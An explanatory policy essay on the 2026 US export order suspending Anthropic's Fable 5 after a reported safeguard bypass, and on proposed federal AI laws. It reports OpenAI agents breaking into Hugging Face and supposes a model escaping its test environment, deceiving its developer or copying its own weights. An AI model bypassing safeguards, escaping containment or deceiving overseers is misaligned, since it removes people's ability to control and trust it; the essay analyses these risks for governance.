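Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter covered both sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreign nationals inside the United States. Export regulations call the second a "deemed export". They treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as shipping it to that person's home country, because someone who learns how to make a controlled item can take the knowledge home.

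Under the order, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a Canadian engineer on a work visa use Fable 5 in a Chicago office. A Canadian colleague at the next desk who had permanent residence did not count as a foreign national and could have kept using the model. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have separated the two, because both were in Chicago.

Even a good nationality check might not have been enough. If a service had a million users in the United States and 3% of them were foreign nationals, a check that caught 99% of those 30,000 people would still miss 300. The 2018 act allows civil fines of up to $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, and BIS can impose them for accidental violations. The 300 mistakes could cost the company $90 million.

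Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and it reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship. If it does, a similar order might cut off only foreigners.

### Whether using a model is an export

According to Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, the United States had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). He thinks the legal basis is plausible, and clearest for the model's weights, which are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights; they send questions over the internet and get answers. A control on the weights alone would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly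 including researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

The Harvard essay is more doubtful. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation that Anthropic itself has warned about. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, each use of a model isn't a release just because someone could laboriously copy the model.

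Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, because export rules cover information necessary to develop controlled items, including some tools for cyberattack. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify the answers or controlled items at issue. It also relied on a rule about military intelligence in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, yet it covered every foreign national, including citizens of American allies.

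In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover remote use. The government's authority therefore looks weaker over the customers, who were nearly everyone affected, than over the few foreign employees who could handle the weights.

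No court decided whether the 2018 act allowed the order, so the Commerce Department can rely on the same reading of the law next time. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. The company argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms that Legion dropped the case once access returned. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing.

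### What the government feared, and Anthropic's answer

Anthropic considered Fable 5 safe for the public because of its safeguards. If attackers could fully remove them, they would have something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way around some of those safeguards. Rozenshtein summarises the government's case, as described by former White House AI czar David Sacks: the bypass could help someone make a cyber weapon work, and Anthropic refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the government turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

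Anthropic disputed the danger the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The demonstration Anthropic had reviewed revealed a few minor, already known flaws. The company later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

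These tests are good evidence of what Amazon's researchers found, but weaker evidence of what a determined attacker might have found by the same route. Anthropic says the bypass unlocked no ability unique to Mythos 5, and the government has published nothing that contradicts this, but almost all the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which the order hurt. The one partial check comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing centre. Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and found both extremely strong.

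Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that Anthropic would also look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for government research. Ten days before the order, the White House had described such early access as voluntary.

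### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone. On 26 June it instead released a limited preview to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said that officials had requested this. Sam Altman called it "bad news". According to CNA, he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

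The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order against Anthropic turned such requests into requirements. OpenAI had good reason to accept a delay of about two weeks after seeing a competitor lose its best product overnight. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, so other developers can't be sure what the government will ask of them.

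OpenAI might have agreed anyway. The company says it had already shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities, and developers often release risky models through a short preview with trusted partners. But a developer can't easily show that it agreed freely when officials could send it the same kind of letter.

### The charge of retaliation

Some critics doubt that security was the real reason for the order. In February Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. EFF, a digital rights group, sees the export controls as an extension of that campaign and points out that similar models from other companies faced only voluntary testing. Hegseth added to this suspicion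 when he celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

The sequence of events fits the government's account at least as well. Commerce imposed the controls after Amazon's report and lifted them after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations, which would be unlikely if the whole government wanted to ruin the company. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, mentions another theory, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. He thinks the public may never learn which explanation is right.

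Two courts have ruled on the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label, with opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this designation rests on a different statute, which covers a supplier that manipulates how its product works, whatever its motive. The majority counted Anthropic's training of restrictions into Claude as manipulation. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. After the ruling, Anthropic said it was considering further review (ETV Bharat, *US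 Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

Neither court considered the export order. Lin's ruling makes the charge of retaliation more believable, because she found that the president and the Pentagon had already punished Anthropic for its speech. The ruling doesn't establish why the Commerce Department acted in June.

### The case for acting without a statute

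No other part of the government could have acted as fast in June. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, the voluntary framework was not due until August, and an ordinary regulation takes months. If the bypass had been as serious as Sacks said, attackers might have used it within days. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model.

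A hypothetical calculation shows when acting quickly is worth the risk of a mistake. Suppose officials estimate a 2% chance that a bypass is serious, and a serious one would cause $1 billion of damage a day. The expected damage is $20 million a day, so if a shutdown costs the company and its customers $10 million a day, officials should order it. If tests then lower the estimate to 0.2%, the expected damage falls to $2 million a day and the shutdown does more harm than good.

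A shutdown that is justified on the first evening can stop being justified within a week. Anthropic said within hours that other models could do what Fable 5 had done, and a few days of testing could probably have confirmed or refuted that. The public doesn't know when officials reached their own conclusion, or why the order lasted as long as it did.

The order's benefit was also limited if Anthropic's tests were right. GPT-5.5 remained available, and the American export letter to Anthropic did not restrict Kimi K2.7. Meanwhile, companies that used Fable 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software had to use weaker tools.

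Foreign customers have the most reason to remember the episode. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access days later. Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, expects other countries to weigh American models that they could lose at any time against less advanced domestic or Chinese ones. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two critics of heavy AI regulation, predict in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* that companies will also delay new models if they can't tell what might provoke an order.

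### Standard, evidence, notice, appeal and consistency

Commerce had published no standard for when a bypass justifies withdrawing a model. The lack of a standard matters because every developer's safeguards have gaps. Anthropic said that applying the same test to every developer would essentially halt new releases across the industry. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since begun to draft a scale that rates a bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score low for added ability. But companies wrote the scale, and it doesn't bind officials.

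The evidence that Anthropic received was also thin. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the government should have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. A written finding seems a reasonable minimum, but requiring ongoing harm seems too strict, because a government that learned that a public model could disable power stations shouldn't have to wait for someone to try it before acting.

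Ninety minutes' notice is defensible in a real emergency, and the White House says it had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. Customers had no warning. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, a Cato Institute article, Frazier (2026) argues more broadly that people should be able to learn the rules in advance and adjust their conduct, but that few developers could have expected export law to apply to ordinary use of a model.

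Challenging the order would have been difficult. Export regulations let a company appeal to a senior official at the Commerce Department, but the order normally stays in force during the appeal. The 2018 act also exempts most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to ask a court to overturn an agency's arbitrary decision. Anthropic used that law successfully against the Pentagon in August. To overturn the export order in court, it would have had to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that officials had judged the evidence badly.

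Frazier argues that the government should treat like cases alike, so it should have restricted other companies' models with advanced cyber abilities too. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to do so. The government could respond that a gap in Fable 5's safeguards might be more dangerous than the same gap in GPT-5.5's, because the underlying model is better at hacking. That would justify closer scrutiny of Fable 5, but it doesn't explain why one company received an order and the other a request.

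The order is harder to defend when compared with the government's response in July. The government shut down two models over a bypass that had caused no known harm, yet it issued no such order to OpenAI when that company's agents broke into Hugging Face a month later. An export letter would have achieved less against OpenAI, since the main attacking model was never on sale and OpenAI stopped the tests itself. Even so, the government responded far more heavily to a suspected weakness than to an actual attack, largely because export law happened to let it stop sales, while no federal law let it stop a test.

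### Presidential regulation

The law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call it "presidential regulation" when a president uses his own legal powers to regulate business without the public process that agencies normally follow. The June order only partly fits this description, because Congress gave export powers to the Commerce Department and Lutnick sent the letter. But White House officials took part in the talks, and the public had no chance to comment on the demands.

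An essay in Just Security says that under Trump, this style of government relies on alliances with self-interested business leaders and control over the movement of goods, money and information when officials can't just compel a company. The essay adds that these techniques are much older than Trump's presidency. The executive order of 2 June asked for cooperation, and the export order showed what could happen to a company that refused.

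The main problem with this approach is that it produces bargains instead of rules. Anthropic's promises apply only to Anthropic, so the next developer doesn't know what it must do, and the public can't judge whether the promises are adequate. Bargains also let officials show favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. Nobody has reported such a case, but outsiders would have trouble noticing one because the framework is secret.

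Rozenshtein, Frazier and the Atlantic Council all conclude that Congress should write a proper procedure. Anthropic agrees, and its draft bill would have a court decide whether to block a model. The White House accord that Anthropic and five other companies signed in September did not establish such a procedure.

The Atlantic Council proposes that CAISI evaluate models and that BIS restrict a model only after CAISI issues a written finding. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. That limit would not have shortened the June order, which lasted 18 days, so a limit of about a week would be a better safeguard for such a widely used product.

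The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can lead to an order. Outside researchers may hold back for the same reason. Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic, and its report helped the company strengthen Fable 5 but also led to the shutdown of Anthropic's two newest models. An investor that finds the next weakness may prefer to tell only the developer. A law could reduce that risk by protecting people who report weaknesses and by giving officials milder options than a shutdown, such as a repair deadline or a limit on the affected feature.

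## Bills before Congress: auditors, blocking powers and a ban

In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped two Anthropic models without publishing a standard, holding a hearing or asking a judge. Several proposals would set a procedure for such decisions. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model immediately, and the developer might wait weeks for a court. Anthropic's own draft would leave the decision to a judge from the start. Dario Amodei has since asked for a legal speed limit on AI that helps build its successors, while Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence.

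### What the FRONTIER Act requires

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with Lori Trahan on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
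|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model, incident reports |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A public safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | A licensed evaluator that judges whether the company's safeguards are adequate |

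Much of this resembles California's SB 53, but the federal bill counts spending as well as revenue, so it classes some companies as large that California does not. A laboratory that earned $60 million and spent $3 billion would be large under the federal bill and small in California. A laboratory that sold nothing would still fall into the federal bill's lowest tier, however much it spent. The government could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so if better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, only Congress could bring that model under the act.

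The bill would also limit how vague a framework can be. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would have to review those requirements every year. SB 53, by contrast, leaves the thresholds and safeguards to each company.

Developers would have to report critical incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. The categories come from SB 53, except that theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control". It is less clear whether the message board that staff found in June would have qualified. The maximum fine is $1 million, but each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a company that hid a theft for 100 days could owe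 $100 million.

Evaluators of the largest companies would judge safeguards acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. SB 53 has no such standard. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. An evaluator would need to tell 1% from 10%, which nobody can yet do reliably for events that have never happened. A company that predicted $500 billion in benefits could also justify the 10% risk, even if the benefits went to people who were not in danger.

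The evaluator would send its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. This would prevent the company from negotiating the final version before the government sees it. The company would have 14 days to describe what it will do about any problems, and the evaluator would then have seven days to assess that response. The bill doesn't clearly require the company to carry out the recommendations, although the Under Secretary's rules might. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

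### The bill's progress and Trahan's revision

FRONTIER began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that its sponsors released in June and then split so that House committees could work on the parts separately. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the Science Committee approved eleven bills from the package in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. FRONTIER went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no later action as of early September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December.

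Trahan's later rewrite, which Lau and colleagues reported at the end of November, would widen incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement. The July text covers risks from a company's internal use of its models, but an evaluator could treat self-improvement as a minor part of those risks. Naming it would make the duty harder to avoid. Congress had not passed either version by the start of December. Any bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced.

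### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Like FRONTIER, it requires published safety plans, reports on new models and incident reports. The July text of FRONTIER does not protect whistleblowers, but Anthropic's bill does, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. If an evaluator found an imminent risk, it would have 72 hours to tell Commerce.

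The government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. FRONTIER sets the same thresholds but also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by companies has caused harm on this scale. The power could still apply, since both texts base it on what a model might do next.

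Only Commerce could act under Anthropic's draft, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public.

### One dangerous model under two laws

Suppose a very large developer uses a new model only for its own research. On 1 June its evaluator concludes that the model could shut down a regional power grid and has twice escaped its test environment. The company thinks the tests exaggerate the danger and wants to keep using the model.

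Under FRONTIER, the evaluator must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce by 4 June. The Secretary can suspend the model the same day, without waiting for a technical assessment, if they preliminarily determine that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Normally the company would first get a chance to respond and fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too close to allow it. Ignoring the order could cost the company $10 million a day, and the people responsible could go to prison for up to ten years.

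The company has until 14 June to ask for a hearing at Commerce, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence. If it applies on the last day, the Secretary has until 14 July to decide. The provisional order expires on 19 July unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on fresh findings. The company can't go to court until there is a final order, except to argue that the law is unconstitutional. A judge could then overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not just because the judge would have weighed the evidence differently.

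Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce also hears from the evaluator by 4 June, but must then build its own detailed case. If that takes two weeks and the judge takes another two, the halt comes on 2 July. The company can keep using the model until then unless the judge grants a temporary order. Ordinary rules allow federal judges to do so within a day or two.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
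| Commerce hears from the evaluator | By 4 June | By 4 June |
| Who can stop the model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| On what evidence | At first, a preliminary determination | A full case that the judge examines afresh |
| Earliest halt | 4 June | 2 July on the assumptions above, sooner with a temporary order |
| Who reviews the decision before the model stops | Possibly nobody | The judge |

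The two laws could also lead to different outcomes. If the evidence suggested a 40% chance that the model could black out the grid, the Secretary could reasonably suspend it. A judge who needed to find the danger more likely than not would have to refuse, even though few people would accept that risk.

FRONTIER would have improved the June export order by requiring Commerce to state its grounds and the conditions for lifting the order, and to send Congress a copy within three days. The bill also expressly allows a narrower order that restricts only certain uses or groups of users, though Commerce doesn't have to consider one first. But the June controls lasted 18 days. A provisional order that ended so soon would never have reached a judge on any ordinary legal ground, and Commerce would not have had to publish it.

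The bill also makes its emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would discourage another export letter like Anthropic's. A determined administration could still cite a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military.

### The objections to Anthropic's draft

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the draft would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. He is probably right about speed, since Commerce stopped Fable 5 within hours in June and the draft would remove that option. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but doesn't mention the harm of leaving it running. A sensible judge would presumably consider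 both, but a company's lawyers could use the omission to argue that Congress wanted judges to hesitate.

The draft also does not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, objected that a law that displaces state rules should at least create a federal system that can evolve. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research better than FRONTIER's.

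The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone. The company has some reason to fear this, because a federal judge found in August that the administration had illegally punished it for its speech. Courts can protect companies from officials who hold a grudge, but a judge need not review the case before the first suspension. Congress could let the Secretary suspend a model for a week and require a judge's approval for anything longer, which would keep FRONTIER's speed and much of the safeguard Anthropic wants.

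Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

### When the company chooses and pays its evaluator

Both bills let the developer choose and pay its evaluator. Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the result. FRONTIER forbids such payment for the yearly compliance audit, but leaves licensed evaluators' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules. Even an evaluator paid a fixed fee hopes to be hired again the next year. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicts that, without licensing, evaluators will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available".

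A hypothetical evaluator shows the problem. It has three clients, each paying $20 million a year, and expects to keep them for five years. If it reports a serious failure, there is a 30% chance that the client will replace it, which costs it on average

0.3 × $20 million × 5 = $30 million.

If it stays quiet, there is a 5% chance that Commerce discovers this and revokes its licence, which costs it all three clients:

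0.05 × $60 million × 5 = $15 million.

An evaluator that cared only about money would stay quiet, though honesty would cost it less once the chance of discovery passed 10%. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator has no licence to lose, so only its reputation and the rules against false reports would discourage it from staying quiet.

FRONTIER tries to make poor evaluations more likely to be discovered. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to check an earlier one, and would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had warned of the problem. Fathom expects this to produce a competitive market in which evaluators improve their methods and those that do poor work go out of business. But catastrophes are too rare to show which evaluators are good, as failures do in ordinary markets, so the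 system depends on how often Commerce repeats the tests itself.

The bill leaves a gap by not requiring a licence for the firm that audits a large developer's compliance each year. The firm must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer.

Financial auditing offers a precedent. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for advising it, and Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. In response, Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of advice to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors, but companies still pay for their own audits. FRONTIER likewise supervises the evaluator without changing who pays.

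Having the government assign evaluators would remove the $30 million cost of honesty in the example, because the client could not replace them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence, from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when actual pollution was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

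Assigning evaluators may help less with AI, because judging whether a model might deceive its developer is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney. An assigned evaluator might lack the right skills, and officials could assign a hostile evaluator to a company they disliked. Commerce could reduce both risks by choosing evaluators at random from a list of qualified ones and paying them from fees on all the developers.

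Making evaluators pay for harm they negligently missed would push in the same direction, but FRONTIER protects licensed evaluators from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe. The only exception is for claims of death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A practical reason for this protection is that a nonprofit with 50 staff could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and fear of bankruptcy might drive careful evaluators out of the business. A law could instead cap their liability at, for example, three years of fees. That would be enough to encourage care, and an insurer could cover it.

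### The dispute over state laws

FRONTIER would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still pass general laws, regulate how people use AI and protect children. A separate part of the June draft would preempt a wider set of state rules on how developers build models, but that preemption would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, while FRONTIER's has no end date.

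Supporters want one set of rules. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsors the bill, argues in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* that fifty different state laws would make it harder to compete with China. This is a good argument if the laws conflict, but the three frontier laws share most of their definitions. Preemption would mainly protect the companies they cover from stricter state laws in the future.

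In exchange, the public would get licensed evaluators, much larger fines and a federal power to stop a model. That could be a good trade if the Commerce Department used its powers, but if it did not, states could no longer fill the gap with their own rules. The bill reduces that risk by letting state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue companies that break the federal law. Congress could reduce it further by making the federal duties a minimum that states could exceed. A state could then require incident reports within 24 hours, instead of the 72 hours that FRONTIER would set nationwide.

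The bill could also leave companies with no legal duty to follow any framework for up to a year after enactment, because it sets no delay for preemption but gives developers that long to publish their federal frameworks. A court could avoid this gap by reading the word "new" as protecting existing state duties, but that would defeat the sponsors' stated purpose.

Anthropic's draft would preempt much the same laws. According to Hashim, it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It could block a case like Florida's request for an injunction against OpenAI's frontier work. FRONTIER's list doesn't include the power to suspend models, so a state might still be able to create that power.

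### Amodei's speed limit

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published an outline of a stronger law. Its five principles are required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement, and control over the overall pace of frontier development. He rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

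The speed limit is the most original of the five. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which Amodei says could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Safety work is exempt.

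Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which absorbs particles that would otherwise speed up the reaction. For example, if a company takes 120 days to build its first model, and each model cuts the time needed for the next by 30%, the second takes 84 days, the third 59 and the fourth 41. Without a wait, the company finishes six models in the first year. With a 14-day wait after each model it finishes four, and with a 75-day wait, two.

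The difference grows as AI improves. Without a wait, the time between models in this example shrinks towards zero, and people lose any chance to study one model before the next arrives. With a 75-day wait, a company can never finish more than about five models a year, however capable its models become. The calculation exaggerates the delay, since a real company would keep working with its older models during the wait. But the rule has the advantage that it slows companies little while a model takes a year to build, and most when self-improvement is fastest.

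The rule would be hard to enforce. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the code it merges into its systems, so an inspector would have to establish which version of Claude wrote which code. Embedded evaluators could check access logs, and a company could lock a new model out of its research systems. But a company could more easily get around the rule by exploiting its definitions. It could describe each improvement as a minor update that doesn't advance the frontier, or keep training one model continuously so that the waiting period never starts. It could also label ordinary research as safety work, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably often makes it more useful too.

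Chinese competition is the most serious objection. Amodei puts the American lead at six to twelve months at most. If Chinese developers faced no delay, a rule that actually delayed each American model by 75 days would use up a six-month lead after about two and a half models and a twelve-month lead after about five. The loss might be smaller, because some Chinese developers train on the answers of American models and would have fewer new models to learn from. Even so, a domestic speed limit provides only a fixed amount of time, so Amodei's earlier essay also proposed coordinating with China and continuing to limit exports to it.

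Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, is more worried about the regulator than about AI. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan blog, he complains that Amodei does not say how to control the officials who would have the power to stop a model. He also expects large companies to write the rules in their own favour. The worry about officials is reasonable after the events of June, and Anthropic's October draft, though flawed, addressed it by requiring a judge. The objection about large companies applies less well to the speed limit, because a rule that holds back only the leaders gives the companies behind them time to catch up.

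The best argument for making the rule compulsory is that a voluntary wait slows the company that adopts it and leaves its rivals free to overtake it. Between mid-October and 18 November, Google released four new frontier models, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was preparing to delay its next one.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September, would permanently prohibit developing or deploying superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. According to Casar's press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would also immediately halt certain dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of people.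 Amodei would allow that work to continue after a wait, as long as people stayed involved.

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", in which a court forces a company to dissolve and give up its charter, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

The case for a ban is that some mistakes can't be corrected. If an evaluator finds a fault in an ordinary model, the company can withdraw it. But if a system could outwit everyone trying to control it, finding the fault afterwards would be no use, so the only reliable time to stop is before anyone builds it. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most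 likely result of the current path. The sponsors note that companies have promised to stop if safety fell behind, but they don't trust companies to keep that promise.

The definition is the weakest part of the bill. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The September press release instead requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Neither version specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert in each field. Models already on sale write and program better than most people, so a prosecutor using the broader wording could argue that they are superintelligent. Courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

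A separate part of the definition covers systems able to disempower humanity or overthrow the government. This part describes the danger better, but nobody can test directly for such an ability. Regulators would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as hacking, deception and copying a model's own weights to another computer, and specialists would disagree about where to set the threshold for each.

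Inspectors could probably detect a large violation today. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second and working at 40% of capacity, needs about a month to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in American laws. Such a cluster uses as much electricity as a small city and is hard to hide. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need about eight years. But if better methods cut the computing power needed by a factor of ten, the hidden cluster would take less than ten months. A ban would therefore become harder to enforce each year, even if everyone obeyed the pause on large models.

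China poses a different problem for the ban than for the speed limit. A country that stops alone may give its rival a decisive advantage if whoever builds superintelligence can control it. But if nobody can control it, the winner of the race loses along with everyone else, and each country has a selfish reason to stop as soon as it believes this. The dispute over China therefore depends largely on whether anyone can control superintelligence, which is an unsettled technical question. The bill's sponsors believe nobody can, and they direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, though he seemed to mean AI in general.

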